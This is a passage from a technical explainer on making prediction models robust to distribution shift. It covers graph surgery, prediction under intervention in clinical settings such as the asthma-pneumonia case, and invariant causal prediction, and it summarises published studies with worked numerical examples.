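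They also used records of 27,633 patients, 388 of whom had a form of sepsis that affects blood clotting. They removed 90% of the treated patients without sepsis from the training data, so that treatment became a misleading sign of the disease. They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that penalises false alarms heavily when a disease is rare. The ordinary model scored higher than the adjusted one on data with the same bias (0.45 against 0.38), but lower on unbiased data (0.24 against 0.30). The patients were real, but the researchers created the shift themselves and knew its form when they chose the correction.

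### Simulations and bike rentals

The aspirin simulation in which the pruning method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues often chose both inputs also tested surgery. Its mechanisms were linear, and its environments differed in how strongly smoking influenced aspirin use. Surgery trained on 1,000 patients from one environment, while ordinary regression and the pruning method trained on 10,000 from ten. Each run had 100 test environments, and only surgery was consistently stable. The pruning method was also stable when it chose no inputs, but it was then less accurate than surgery. Ordinary regression was the most accurate of the three in environments similar to the training ones, but its error grew quickly as the environments became less similar.

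In a second set of runs, smoking's influence on cancer varied instead, so the mark is on the target, cancer. The error of surgery again stayed roughly constant. The pruning method used all the inputs in 60% of runs and usually none in the rest, and neither choice is stable in this setting.

These simulations favour surgery because it had the correct graph and the shifts were very large. The researchers drew the training coefficients from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, then tested values from −100 to 100 in the first experiment and from −10 to 10 in the second.

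The bike-rental test is harder, because nobody knows the true graph. The data cover 17,379 hours over two years, and the task is to predict the square root of the number of rentals from temperature, "feeling" temperature, wind speed and humidity. Subbaswamy and colleagues proposed a graph in which unrecorded factors such as the time of year confound weather and rentals. They marked temperature, wind and humidity as varying by season. If that graph is right, no stable set of inputs exists. Within each year they trained on three seasons and tested on the fourth, with these mean squared errors:

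| Test season | Least squares | Anchor regression | Graph pruning | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 42.2 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 39.5 |
| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
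| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 44.4 |

Surgery has the lowest error in three of the eight seasons. Averaged over all eight, it does slightly worse than least squares (34.7 against 33.9), and anchor regression, which guards against shifts of limited size, does best at 33.5. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that surgery tends to win where least squares has a high error, and attribute this to its stability. But in the third season of year 2, when least squares has its highest error, surgery's error of 54.8 is the highest in the table, even though the method is meant to protect against the worst case. The graph may be wrong, or the linear models used to fit it may be too crude, and this test can't show which.

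In the work on the hierarchy, Subbaswamy and colleagues used the same data to measure how stability affects average error. They trained random forests on one season at a time and tested them on the other three. A stable model using only humidity and wind speed had an average error of 58, compared with 51 for a model using all the inputs. The full model's errors varied much more, over a range of 105 compared with 35. The stable model came from pruning, and the researchers chose its inputs with data from all four seasons, so the comparison provides little evidence about surgery itself. It does suggest that a developer who cares about the typical season and can tolerate an occasional bad one should use all the inputs.

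### Worst-case error and the choice of inputs

Subbaswamy and colleagues show that surgery has the smallest worst-case squared error of any continuous predictor under either of two conditions. Both require the ID algorithm to find a formula with all the unmarked inputs in use. The first condition is that this formula matches an ordinary conditional distribution, as it does when pruning would have been enough. The second is that the formula does not depend on the values of the marked variables. The front-door predictor meets the second condition because the dose drops out of its formula.

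The aspirin predictor meets neither condition. For a patient in pain, it predicts a risk of 0.67 with aspirin and 0.50 without, so the marked variable still affects the prediction. The loss is trivial in this case, because surgery's worst mean squared error over all possible prescribing policies is 0.1304, and no predictor's worst error can be lower than 0.1303.

The loss can be larger. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) proves that a predictor using all the stable information can have a higher worst-case error than one using less of it. Two changes to the aspirin example show this. First, doctors prescribe aspirin because they suspect cancer, so the arrow runs from cancer to aspirin. Second, aspirin dulls pain so thoroughly that pain gives no information about cancer in patients who take it. Surgery now predicts 0.20 for anyone on aspirin. For patients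 not on aspirin, it predicts 0.50 if they have pain and 0.06 if they don't.

If a hospital gives aspirin to every cancer patient and to nobody else, the cancer patients all get a prediction of 0.20, while some healthy patients, who have pain for other reasons, get 0.50. The mean squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.160 for predicting 0.20 for everyone, because pain now raises the prediction only for patients who don't have cancer.

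Liu and colleagues give a condition on the graph that rules this out when there are no hidden variables and the target's own mechanism is fixed. The condition concerns the variables downstream of any marked variable that the target directly affects. If the target has no arrow to any of these downstream variables, using all the unmarked inputs is optimal. In the modified example, the condition fails because cancer affects aspirin, pain is downstream of aspirin, and cancer also affects pain directly.

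When it fails, one has to choose among sets of inputs, and the loss on held-out training data (step 6) is a poor guide because it measures accuracy under the training policies, which may be very different from the worst one. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that surgery is optimal among stable predictors, but the proof relies on the search returning the best of them, and the search compares them by that same loss. Liu and colleagues instead train a small neural network for each candidate set to find values of the marked variables that maximize the predictor's error. They then keep the set with the smallest maximum error.

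Their main test used brain scans and other data to predict how well patients with Alzheimer's disease cope with daily tasks. They divided the patients into seven age groups, trained on four and tested on the other three. The highest error in any test group was 0.890 for their method, 1.069 for the surgery method and 1.399 for ordinary training. Sets of inputs that did better on held-out training data tended to have higher worst-case errors. The age groups were small, with 27 to 240 patients each, and Liu and colleagues repeated the split only three times.

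The search can be slow, since each unmarked input doubles the number of sets to try. The Alzheimer's data had 25 such inputs, so there were more than 33 million sets. Liu and colleagues estimate that searching them all would have taken about 6.4 years. Many of the sets lead to the same predictor, because some inputs add nothing once others are known. Grouping those sets together left 25,307 cases, which took 42 hours to search. The speedup depends on the graph being sparse, and a densely connected graph can still have exponentially many groups.

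Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, drop the restriction to surgery estimators. Their method applies even when the graph and the training data do not determine how a classifier will perform at deployment. It trains neural networks to imitate each mechanism, using the same network wherever a mechanism is shared according to the graph. It then searches for the simulated deployment environment in which the current classifier does worst, generates data from it, and retrains the classifier on all the bad environments found so far. It repeats these steps until the worst case stops getting worse.

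In one simulation, a classifier with error rates of 1% and 4% in the two training environments had a worst-case error of 90%, while one based on the target's causal parents had a worst-case error of 20%. The new method used an effect of the target whose mechanism was fixed, and its worst-case error was about 5%. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the best worst-case classifier, given unlimited data and a correct graph. In practice, its success also depends on the networks finding the worst environment, which is a difficult optimisation problem.

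### When the graph is wrong or unknown

If the graph is wrong, surgery may give no protection, and the modeller gets no warning. Suppose the modeller in the aspirin example overlooks smoking and draws an arrow from aspirin to cancer. Intervening on aspirin then gives the same answer as conditioning on it, so surgery predicts 74% for the patient on aspirin with chest pain, the same as the ordinary model from hospital 1. The procedure still labels this result as stable. Marking a variable unnecessarily can also make predictions less informative. If the modeller marks pain as well as aspirin, surgery intervenes on both and predicts 20% for every patient.

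Subbaswamy and Saria (2020), in *I-SPEC*, try to reduce this dependence by learning the graph from data. They pool the training environments, add the environment as a variable, and test which variables are independent given which others. Several graphs usually fit the results, so the output is a partial graph that leaves the direction of some arrows open. The developer uses this partial graph to decide what to mark, then searches for interventional distributions that are stable in every graph consistent with it. The method assumes that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph and that the tests are accurate. The version of the ID algorithm for partial graphs had also not been proven complete at the time, so failing to find a stable estimator did not show that none existed.

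Subbaswamy and Saria applied this method to 24,787 intensive-care patients at three hospitals to predict death. To create a known problem, they added a simulated variable for the time of day of laboratory tests. It was associated with death in opposite directions at hospitals 1 and 3, and not at all at hospital 2. According to the learned graph, 12 variables might have mechanisms that differed between hospitals. They marked only two of these, test time and type of admission, because those two reflect how a hospital is run. They argued that differences in patients' physiology ought to affect the predictions.

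The models trained at hospital 1 had these median AUCs:

| Variables marked | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Test time and admission type | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| All 12 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Marking every variable that might differ between hospitals reduced accuracy far more than the shift did. Marking two variables improved accuracy slightly at the new hospitals but lowered it by 0.05 at the original one. The researchers had introduced the shift behind that gain themselves, and they learned the graph from all three hospitals, including the two they tested on. A developer selling to a hospital that has not yet shared any data would have to choose which variables to mark without that information.

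## Predicting outcomes when past decisions shaped the data

A developer who builds a model to guide treatment knows that at least one mechanism will change. The training records show how patients fared under the treatment policy of the time, and the model is meant to alter that policy. The result is policy shift, a distribution shift in which the mechanism that assigns treatment differs between training and deployment. Graph surgery can remove a changing policy when the treatment is one of the inputs, but here the doctor needs the prediction before choosing the treatment.

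### The asthma case

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the project's methods learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. Treating them as outpatients based on this rule would have taken away the care that lowered their risk.

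The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers decided not to use the networks on patients because they had surely learned the asthma pattern too, and nobody could inspect them for similar patterns.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more readable model on 14,199 of the project's patients, 10.86% of whom died. The model adds up separate curves for each input and for a few pairs of inputs, and a doctor can look at each curve. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and the researchers suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

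Their remedy is to delete the asthma term or redraw it by hand so that asthma raises the risk. This only works if someone notices the problem, and the editor still doesn't know how high the risk should be. The explanation is also partly a guess. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors said that hospitals had probably admitted asthma patients immediately, possibly to intensive care, and that these patients had probably also sought help sooner because they pay attention to their breathing. Treatment records would not show that patients sought help sooner.

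### Risk under a stated action

In *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, Schulam and Saria (2017) trace the problem to the fact that ordinary training estimates P(Y | X), the distribution of the outcome under whatever treatments past doctors chose. A doctor deciding on treatment needs P(Y[a] | X), where Y[a] is the outcome the patient would have under action a. In the notation of interventions, this is P(Y | do(A = a), X). Medical statisticians call such estimates predictions under intervention.

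The two can be very different, as these invented figures for pneumonia patients show:

| Patients | Share given intensive care | Risk of death with it | Risk of death without it | Risk under past practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 90% | 5% | 25% | 7.0% |
| No asthma | 10% | 6% | 12% | 11.4% |

The last column averages the two risks according to how often doctors gave the treatment. For asthma patients it is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%. An ordinary model learns to predict this column. If a hospital uses the model to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 10%, it sends home the asthma patients, and their death rate rises from 7% to 25%. Deleting asthma from the model would not fix this, because both groups would then get a predicted risk somewhere between 7% and 11.4%.

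A developer can estimate the risk without intensive care from past records under three conditions.

- Consistency: the recorded outcome of a patient who received action a is the outcome Y[a]. This is doubtful if "intensive care" covers very different treatments.
- No hidden confounding: among patients with the same recorded inputs, the doctor's choice of action carries no further information about how they would have fared under either action.
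- Positivity: every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each action.

If all three hold, P(Y[a] | X) equals P(Y | A = a, X), which the records do contain.

Hidden confounding is the most common worry. Suppose half of the asthma patients have mild pneumonia, with a 10% risk of death without intensive care, and half have severe pneumonia, with a 40% risk. The average is still 25%. Doctors can see the difference but don't record it, and they withhold intensive care from 18% of the mild cases and 2% of the severe ones. Among 1,000 asthma patients, 90 mild cases and 10 severe ones then go without it, and 13 of these 100 die. The risk estimated from the records is therefore 13%, about half the true figure. If the doctors had recorded severity, a developer could estimate the two risks separately, although the estimate for severe cases would be based on ten patients. If the doctors had sent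 every severe case to intensive care, positivity would fail and the records would contain no information about the risk to severe cases without it.

Subbaswamy and Saria designed counterfactual normalization partly to avoid needing the second condition. It predicts whether a patient already has a medical condition, and doesn't compare outcomes under treatments the doctor has yet to choose.

### Common shortcuts

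van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, examine three ways in which developers usually handle treatment, and show that none of them generally gives the risk under a stated action.

One approach is to add treatment as an input. The PREDICT model, built from the records of over 400,000 New Zealanders, estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. For a woman who smokes and has a systolic blood pressure of 120, it estimates a risk of 11% if she takes blood pressure medication and 8% if she does not. The difference probably arises because people on medication had high blood pressure in the past, which the model leaves out, so stopping the medication is unlikely to make her safer.

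Adding inputs to a model can also make its estimates worse if the treatment or habit being studied affects those inputs. In a model of Covid-19 deaths among more than 17 million British adults, smokers had a lower risk than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes, and this probably hid part of the harm from smoking. Policy-makers at first took the result to mean that smoking was protective, and France almost excluded smokers from its shielding policies.

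Training only on untreated patients has the same flaw as adding treatment as an input, because those patients differ from the ones whose treatment is still undecided. Training only on treated patients is no better. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of ECMO, a treatment in which a machine takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the main stated aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

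The remaining shortcut is to ignore treatment, as in the asthma case. British family doctors use QRISK3 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* notes that national guidelines suggest considering statins when the estimate exceeds 10%. QRISK3's developers ignored statins that people started during the follow-up period. Someone may therefore fall below the threshold because similar people in the data started taking statins during that period.

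Some psychiatrists reject the claim that any non-causal model may be futile or harmful. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) argue in *Precision psychiatry* that clinical prediction models aim to estimate a probability, not the effect of changing a risk factor. Van Geloven and colleagues also accept non-causal models for planning care or offering psychological support. The psychiatrists' objection is weaker when doctors use the prediction to choose a treatment that changes the predicted risk.

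### The counterfactual Gaussian process

Hospital patients receive treatments at irregular times, and each new measurement may prompt another treatment. Schulam and Saria built a model for such data. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. Given a patient's measurements so far, it produces an expected future curve and a margin of uncertainty. Their counterfactual version adds the effect of each treatment to the curve and describes the records as a product of three factors, each of which depends on the patient's history:

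(when events occur) × (the value measured) × (the treatment chosen)

The middle factor is the outcome model, and the other two describe the hospital's usual practices. To make a prediction, the developer uses only the outcome model and gives it a proposed series of treatments, or none. An ordinary Gaussian process instead averages over the treatments that patients in the training data went on to receive.

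The method assumes consistency, and it assumes that no unrecorded factor that predicts future outcomes also affected the timing or choice of treatments. It also assumes that the timing of measurements is uninformative. This last assumption fails if nurses measure a patient more often because the patient looks unwell and don't record why.

Schulam and Saria tested the method on simulated patients over 24 hours. Each patient has a severity marker, with high values meaning good health. The marker declines in some patients and stays stable in others, and each treatment raises it for two hours. They trained both kinds of model under three treatment policies. At hour 12, every model scored the same test patients' risk of deteriorating from 0 to 1. The AUC measures how well each model identified patients whose marker would end below zero without treatment.

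| Training policy | Change in score from policy A, ordinary | Change in score from policy A, counterfactual | AUC, ordinary | AUC, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: treats sicker patients more often | 0 | 0 | 0.853 | 0.872 |
| B: treats healthier patients more often | 0.083 | 0.001 | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| C: also depends on an unrecorded patient type | 0.162 | 0.128 | 0.806 | 0.829 |

Switching from policy A to policy B changed the ordinary model's scores for the same patients by about eight points out of a hundred, but left the counterfactual model's scores almost unchanged. Under policy C, which violates the assumption of no hidden confounding, the counterfactual model was also unstable. It still had a higher AUC than the ordinary model, but its patient rankings under policies A and C were less consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.562 compared with 0.640 for the ordinary model.

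The simulation gave both models the right family of curves, which can't be guaranteed with real hospital data. Schulam and Saria also fitted the model to blood tests from 428 intensive-care patients with signs of kidney failure. Its average error over the next 24 hours was about 15% lower than that of a similar model that ignored dialysis. This comparison covers only the treatments patients received. The researchers could judge the predictions for other treatments only by whether they looked reasonable.

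### Accurate models that cause harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that monitoring a model after deployment may not expose a bad one. In the paper's example, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then gives radiotherapy only to patients with a good prognosis, meaning those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients who would have benefited.

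Suppose the two groups are equally large, and 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the other group, 40% survive with it and 20% without. After deployment, survival in this group falls from 40% to 20%, while the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the wider gap in survival between the groups makes patients easier to rank.

van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. They prove that this always happens when doctors treat only patients with a good predicted outcome and the treatment harms nobody. Whether deployment did harm depends on the earlier policy. If everyone used to receive the treatment, some patients have lost it. If nobody did, some have gained it, and the same rise in AUC accompanies an improvement.

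A model's AUC can also fall because the model is helping patients. Suppose a model divides people into two equal groups, one with a 30% risk of a heart attack and the other with a 10% risk, and doctors give the high-risk group a drug that halves its risk. The AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56 because the drug works. A hospital would be wrong to withdraw the model because of this drop.

Calibration is no better as a measure of benefit. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk, 20% have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then deploying it either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check after deployment would show that 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive, whereas the model predicted 40%. The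 usual response is to refit the model on the new data, but it would then predict 20% survival, making it seem even more justified to withhold treatment.

These proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no input and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. In the researchers' simulations, the AUC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1, without extreme treatment effects. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how the harm could persist. If doctors follow a model and avoid ECMO for stem-cell transplant patients because few survive, they may not notice when better equipment improves these patients' chances. Using the model then causes positivity to fail, because new records contain no stem-cell transplant patients who received ECMO.

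### Repeated visits and several treatments

Predictions under intervention often take the treatment's effect from randomised trials and the rest of the model from patient records. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* that this can count the treatment's benefit twice when the patient returns. Suppose someone has a 10% risk and a systolic blood pressure of 140, and a drug would cut the risk by a fifth, to 8%, by lowering the pressure to 130. At the next visit, the model's inputs include both the drug and the lower pressure. If the model reduces the risk by a fifth for each, it predicts 6.4% instead of 8%, even though the treatment has only worked as expected.

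Sperrin and colleagues first propose to keep using the blood pressure measured before treatment. That becomes impractical with many treatments, and medical records rarely show who changed their diet or took up exercise. They therefore also model treatments by their effects on risk factors, assuming that any way of lowering blood pressure by ten points has the same effect on risk through blood pressure. This approach requires a correct causal graph, and they say the assumption of equal effects needs further study.

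The models were applied to 4 million people in British primary care. Fixing the effects of risk factors at their causal values made calibration worse, with an average gap of about 0.5 percentage points between predicted and observed risk. The gap fell to 0.1 points with an ordinary model for the first visit and a causal one for later changes. But a close match with observed risks doesn't show that the predicted effect of a treatment is right.

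### Testing predictions without a trial

Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, cite a review in which none of 13 studies in this field had assessed how well their predictions performed. Such assessment is difficult because nobody observes how a treated patient would have fared without treatment. To test predictions for people who never start treatment, the paper's method drops patients from the test data when they start it. It then gives more weight to the remaining patients who were less likely to stay untreated.

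In the example with mild and severe pneumonia, each untreated mild case gets a weight of 1/0.18, or about 5.6, and each untreated severe case gets a weight of 1/0.02, or 50. The 13 deaths among 100 untreated patients then represent 250 deaths among 1,000, which gives the correct risk of 25%. Without the weights, a model that correctly predicted 25% would appear to overestimate the risk by nearly a factor of two. But four deaths among the severe cases account for 200 of the 250, so the estimate depends heavily on a few patients.

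The weights also require a record of severity. Without one, the death rate is 13% in both the training and test data, so the wrong model passes the test. The records would look the same if asthma patients had a 13% risk without intensive care and doctors chose whom to treat at random, and more records of the same kind can't show which explanation is correct. Counting untreated patients of each recorded kind partly checks positivity, but Schulam and Saria stress that the assumptions linking their model to counterfactual outcomes can't be tested statistically. They recommend sensitivity analysis and medical judgement about whether the assumptions are plausible.

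Random assignment removes hidden confounding, but van Geloven and colleagues caution that trials are often too small, and their entry criteria too strict, to support predictions for individual patients. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes a substitute for settings where a model's score alone determines treatment and both the model and its threshold change over time. The method estimates the effect of treatment at a given risk level from treated and untreated earlier patients whose scores would have been similar.

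Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial to find out whether a model helps patients. The trial gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. This measures the effect of using the model, even if some of its predictions are wrong.

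## Finding stable variables by comparing environments

Graph pruning and graph surgery both start from a causal graph. A developer without one may still have labelled data from several environments, such as hospitals or regions, and can check whether a set of inputs has the same relation to the target in all of them. If the relation differs, some mechanism behind it has changed, and the developer can reject the set without knowing which mechanism. A set that passes the check is a candidate for a stable predictor, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the environments differ.

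### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this check into a procedure for finding the target's causal parents.

1. List every subset of the inputs, including the empty set.
2. Test whether each subset has the same relation to the target in every training environment. In the linear version, this means the same regression coefficients and the same distribution of errors.
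3. Return the inputs that belong to every subset that passes.

The set of causal parents should pass, because changes elsewhere in the system don't change the target's mechanism. Other sets may pass too, and the data can't show which of them is the set of parents. But an input that appears in every passing set must be a causal parent.

This gives a simple guarantee. Let S* be the set of causal parents and Ŝ the set that the procedure returns. If each test wrongly rejects a stable set with probability at most α, then

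P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

If S* passes its test, it is one of the sets in the intersection, so Ŝ can't contain anything outside S*. S* fails its test with probability at most α, so the probability that Ŝ contains a false parent is also at most α. Mistakes about the other subsets can't put a false parent into the result, so there is no need to correct for running thousands of tests.

The guarantee assumes that the target's mechanism is the same in all the training environments and that no hidden confounder affects both the target and its parents. The developer doesn't need to know which variables changed between environments, or how. Peters and colleagues also describe a version that allows some hidden confounding, but its tests are much harder to compute.

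Two tests are available for the linear case. The more thorough one fits a regression to all environments but one and checks how well it predicts the one left out. The faster one fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in every environment.

### An example with one cause and one effect

The pollutant example from the first section had exposure X₁, disease severity Y and a blood marker X₂:

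Y = X₁ + ε  and  X₂ = Y + η

Both noise terms have variance 1. Suppose the data come from two towns, and exposure has variance 1 in town A and 4 in town B. With unlimited data, the best linear predictors and their mean squared errors are as follows.

| Inputs | Town A | Error | Town B | Error | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | no |
| X₁ | X₁ | 1 | X₁ | 1 | yes |
| X₂ | ⅔ X₂ | 0.67 | ⅚ X₂ | 0.83 | no |
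| X₁ and X₂ | (X₁ + X₂)/2 | 0.5 | (X₁ + X₂)/2 | 0.5 | yes |

The marker alone fails because a high reading can come from severe disease or from noise in the marker. Severity varies more in town B, so a high reading there is more likely to mean severe disease. This difference no longer matters once exposure is also an input. Two sets pass, {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}, and their intersection is {X₁}, where X₁ is the true cause.

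A developer who wants accurate predictions might prefer the larger set, since it halves the error in both towns and has passed the same test. Suppose a third town uses a different assay for the marker, whose reading falls as the disease gets worse, so X₂ = −Y + η. Exposure has variance 1, as in town A. The predictor (X₁ + X₂)/2 now has an error of 3.5, worse than the 2 from ignoring both inputs. The predictor X₁ still has an error of 1.

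The two training towns differed only in how much exposure varied. The marker responded to disease in the same way in both, so the test could not show whether that response would stay the same elsewhere. If the third town had been in the training data, {X₁, X₂} would have failed the test. Stability across the training environments is evidence of stability only under the kinds of change that occurred among them.

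### Why the result is often empty

Invariant causal prediction returned the right answer here, but it often returns no variables. If exposure had the same variance in both towns, every set would pass, including the empty one, so the intersection would be empty. The same happens whenever all the data come from one environment.

Small samples can produce empty results too, because they make the test less able to reject unstable sets. In the example, a single regression on the marker, fitted to both towns, has an error variance of 0.70 in town A and 0.85 in town B. With 100 people from each town, a test that compares these variances will usually miss the difference. Then {X₁} and {X₂} both pass, and the result is empty because they share no input. Closely correlated inputs cause the same problem, since either can replace the other.

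An empty result can also mean that no set passed, perhaps because the target's own mechanism changed. The two cases require different responses, so a developer should check the list of passing sets as well as their intersection.

Peters and colleagues prove that the procedure finds all the parents in a linear model with normally distributed noise, given unlimited data and sufficiently varied environments. The environments are varied enough if each input has one that intervenes on it alone and changes its mean or the variance of its noise. A single extra environment can be enough if it disturbs the noise of all the inputs at once. Sometimes intervening on one well-placed parent is enough to find the others. Intervening on an effect of the target only shows that the effect isn't a parent.

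In simulations, the procedure kept its rate of false inclusions below the guaranteed limit of 5%, while every competing method exceeded 40% in some settings. But it was the best method for recovering the exact set of parents in only 23 of 100 settings, while a method that exploits non-normal noise was best in 54.

The main test on real data used the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, measured in 160 normal samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. When the procedure named one gene as a cause of another, the researchers checked the claim using the strain that lacked the first gene, which they had kept out of the training data. They counted the claim as correct if the second gene's activity in that strain fell in the lowest or highest 1% of its normal range. Only eight claims that the researchers could check met their very strict standard of statistical evidence. Six of the eight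 were correct, while random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time. For each of the other methods, at most two of the top eight claims were correct. With a looser requirement on how well the model fits, 9 of 21 claims were correct, so the result depends somewhat on the settings.

Environments can also be made by splitting a single dataset. Peters and colleagues split records of 4,739 American school pupils by whether they lived within 10 miles of a four-year college, then looked for causes of earning a bachelor's degree. Of 8,192 possible sets of inputs, 1,565 passed the test for stability. Only two inputs had an effect distinguishable from zero in all of those sets: the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree. A split like this is valid if the splitting variable isn't an effect of the target. Distance to a college qualifies because it comes before graduation.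 Splitting by later salary would be invalid because it would select people partly by whether they had graduated, which would change the relation between the degree and its causes.

### Choosing the set that predicts best

Invariant causal prediction is designed to avoid false claims about causes, which makes it a poor way to choose inputs for prediction. If the training environments are all alike, it returns no inputs, when the sensible choice is probably to use all of them. The subset search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore keeps the tests but picks the passing set with the lowest error on held-out training data, rather than intersecting all the passing sets.

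This reverses the effect of a lenient test. In invariant causal prediction, letting more sets pass shrinks the intersection, so the result is more cautious. In subset search, it makes the most accurate set more likely to pass. If the test rejects nothing, subset search selects all the inputs, which amounts to ordinary training on the pooled data.

In the pollutant example, subset search chooses {X₁, X₂}, the set whose error rises to 3.5 in the third town. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the method usually keeps a non-causal input if that input's mechanism doesn't change during training.

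Subset search works much better when the training environments are varied. It was tested on simulated problems with three causes of the target and three other inputs whose relation to the target varied. With more than five training environments, it predicted about as well in new environments as a regression on the true causes. Testing every subset took 1.6 seconds with 10 inputs but was not feasible with 30. For larger problems, one can first select a smaller group of inputs, or use a greedy search that adds or removes one input at a time. The greedy search took about a second with 30 inputs, but it is not guaranteed to find the best subset.

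They also used the yeast data to predict a gene's activity from up to ten others. Each test strain lacked one of those ten genes. In 39 problems, the missing gene was a cause of the target, so its relation to the target should still have held after the deletion. In 269 others, it was strongly correlated with the target but not a cause. Ordinary regression on the pooled data did well in the causal problems and badly in the non-causal ones. Always predicting the average did comparatively well only in the non-causal problems. Subset search gave reasonable predictions in both groups and made fewer severe mistakes than ordinary regression in the non-causal group. On a separate dataset about schools, it did about as well as pooling, which the researchers attribute to the schools being fairly similar.

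Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary training frequently beats these methods on realistic benchmarks. The training environments usually don't determine which set of variables is stable, and a stable set may predict poorly in the environment where the model is deployed. They use a few labels from deployment to choose among the candidate sets, as a later section describes. Methods that search for stable sets also need inputs that mean something individually, unlike the pixels of an X-ray. Invariant risk minimisation, covered in the next section, learns its own features for this reason.

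Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suggest a more careful option: keep all the passing sets and report the range of their predictions. In the pollutant example, the two predictions differ by (X₁ − X₂)/2. The mean square of this difference is 0.5 in the training towns and 1.5 in the third town, so the developer would see that something had changed. Calculating the difference doesn't require knowing anybody's disease severity.

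### Adding unlabelled data from deployment

That warning comes from unlabelled data, which often arrive well before the outcomes do. Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, use such data to rule out unsafe sets of variables before making predictions. They assume that the training data are complete and that every variable except the target is recorded at deployment.

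This method looks for a set of inputs that d-separates the target from the switch between training and deployment. That d-separation can't be tested directly, because the test would require comparing the target in both environments. Instead, as in I-SPEC, the method uses the independencies that can be tested to narrow down the possible graphs, and it excludes any set that might not d-separate the two. Among the remaining sets, it chooses one that predicts well in training. The method allows hidden confounders, and the developer doesn't need to know the graph or which variables the deployment environment changes.

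In the pollutant example, severity varies more in town B than in town A, but the difference disappears given exposure. The arrow between the two variables must therefore run from exposure to severity. Exposure and the marker are independent given severity, so the next arrow runs from severity to the marker. Exposure and the marker were positively correlated in training but are negatively correlated in the third town. If the move to the third town did not affect severity directly, the change must be in the marker, so {X₁} is the safe choice.

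That "if" is one of the method's assumptions, and the method depends heavily on it. Suppose that the marker works as before in the third town, but exposure now protects people, so that Y = −X₁ + ε. With normally distributed variables, exposure and the marker have the same joint distribution as when the assay was reversed, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two situations. But the right choice is now (X₁ + X₂)/2, which has an error of 1.5, compared with 5 for X₁.

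Magliacane and colleagues call the assumption strong, but they think the problem generally can't be solved without something like it. They consider it reasonable for gene deletions, because deleting one gene should directly affect only that gene's activity, and the target is a different gene. It's harder to defend for a new hospital, which may differ from the old ones in many ways, including how it diagnoses the disease.

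They also assume that any independence involving the target in training holds at deployment. Like I-SPEC, they assume that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph. This second assumption can fail when two effects cancel out. For example, a drug may raise the risk of a stroke by one route and lower it equally by another, so the data show no association between the drug and strokes.

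### Making environments from one dataset

All of these methods need data from environments that differ, but many developers have data from only one. In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) try to create the differences by reweighting a single dataset.

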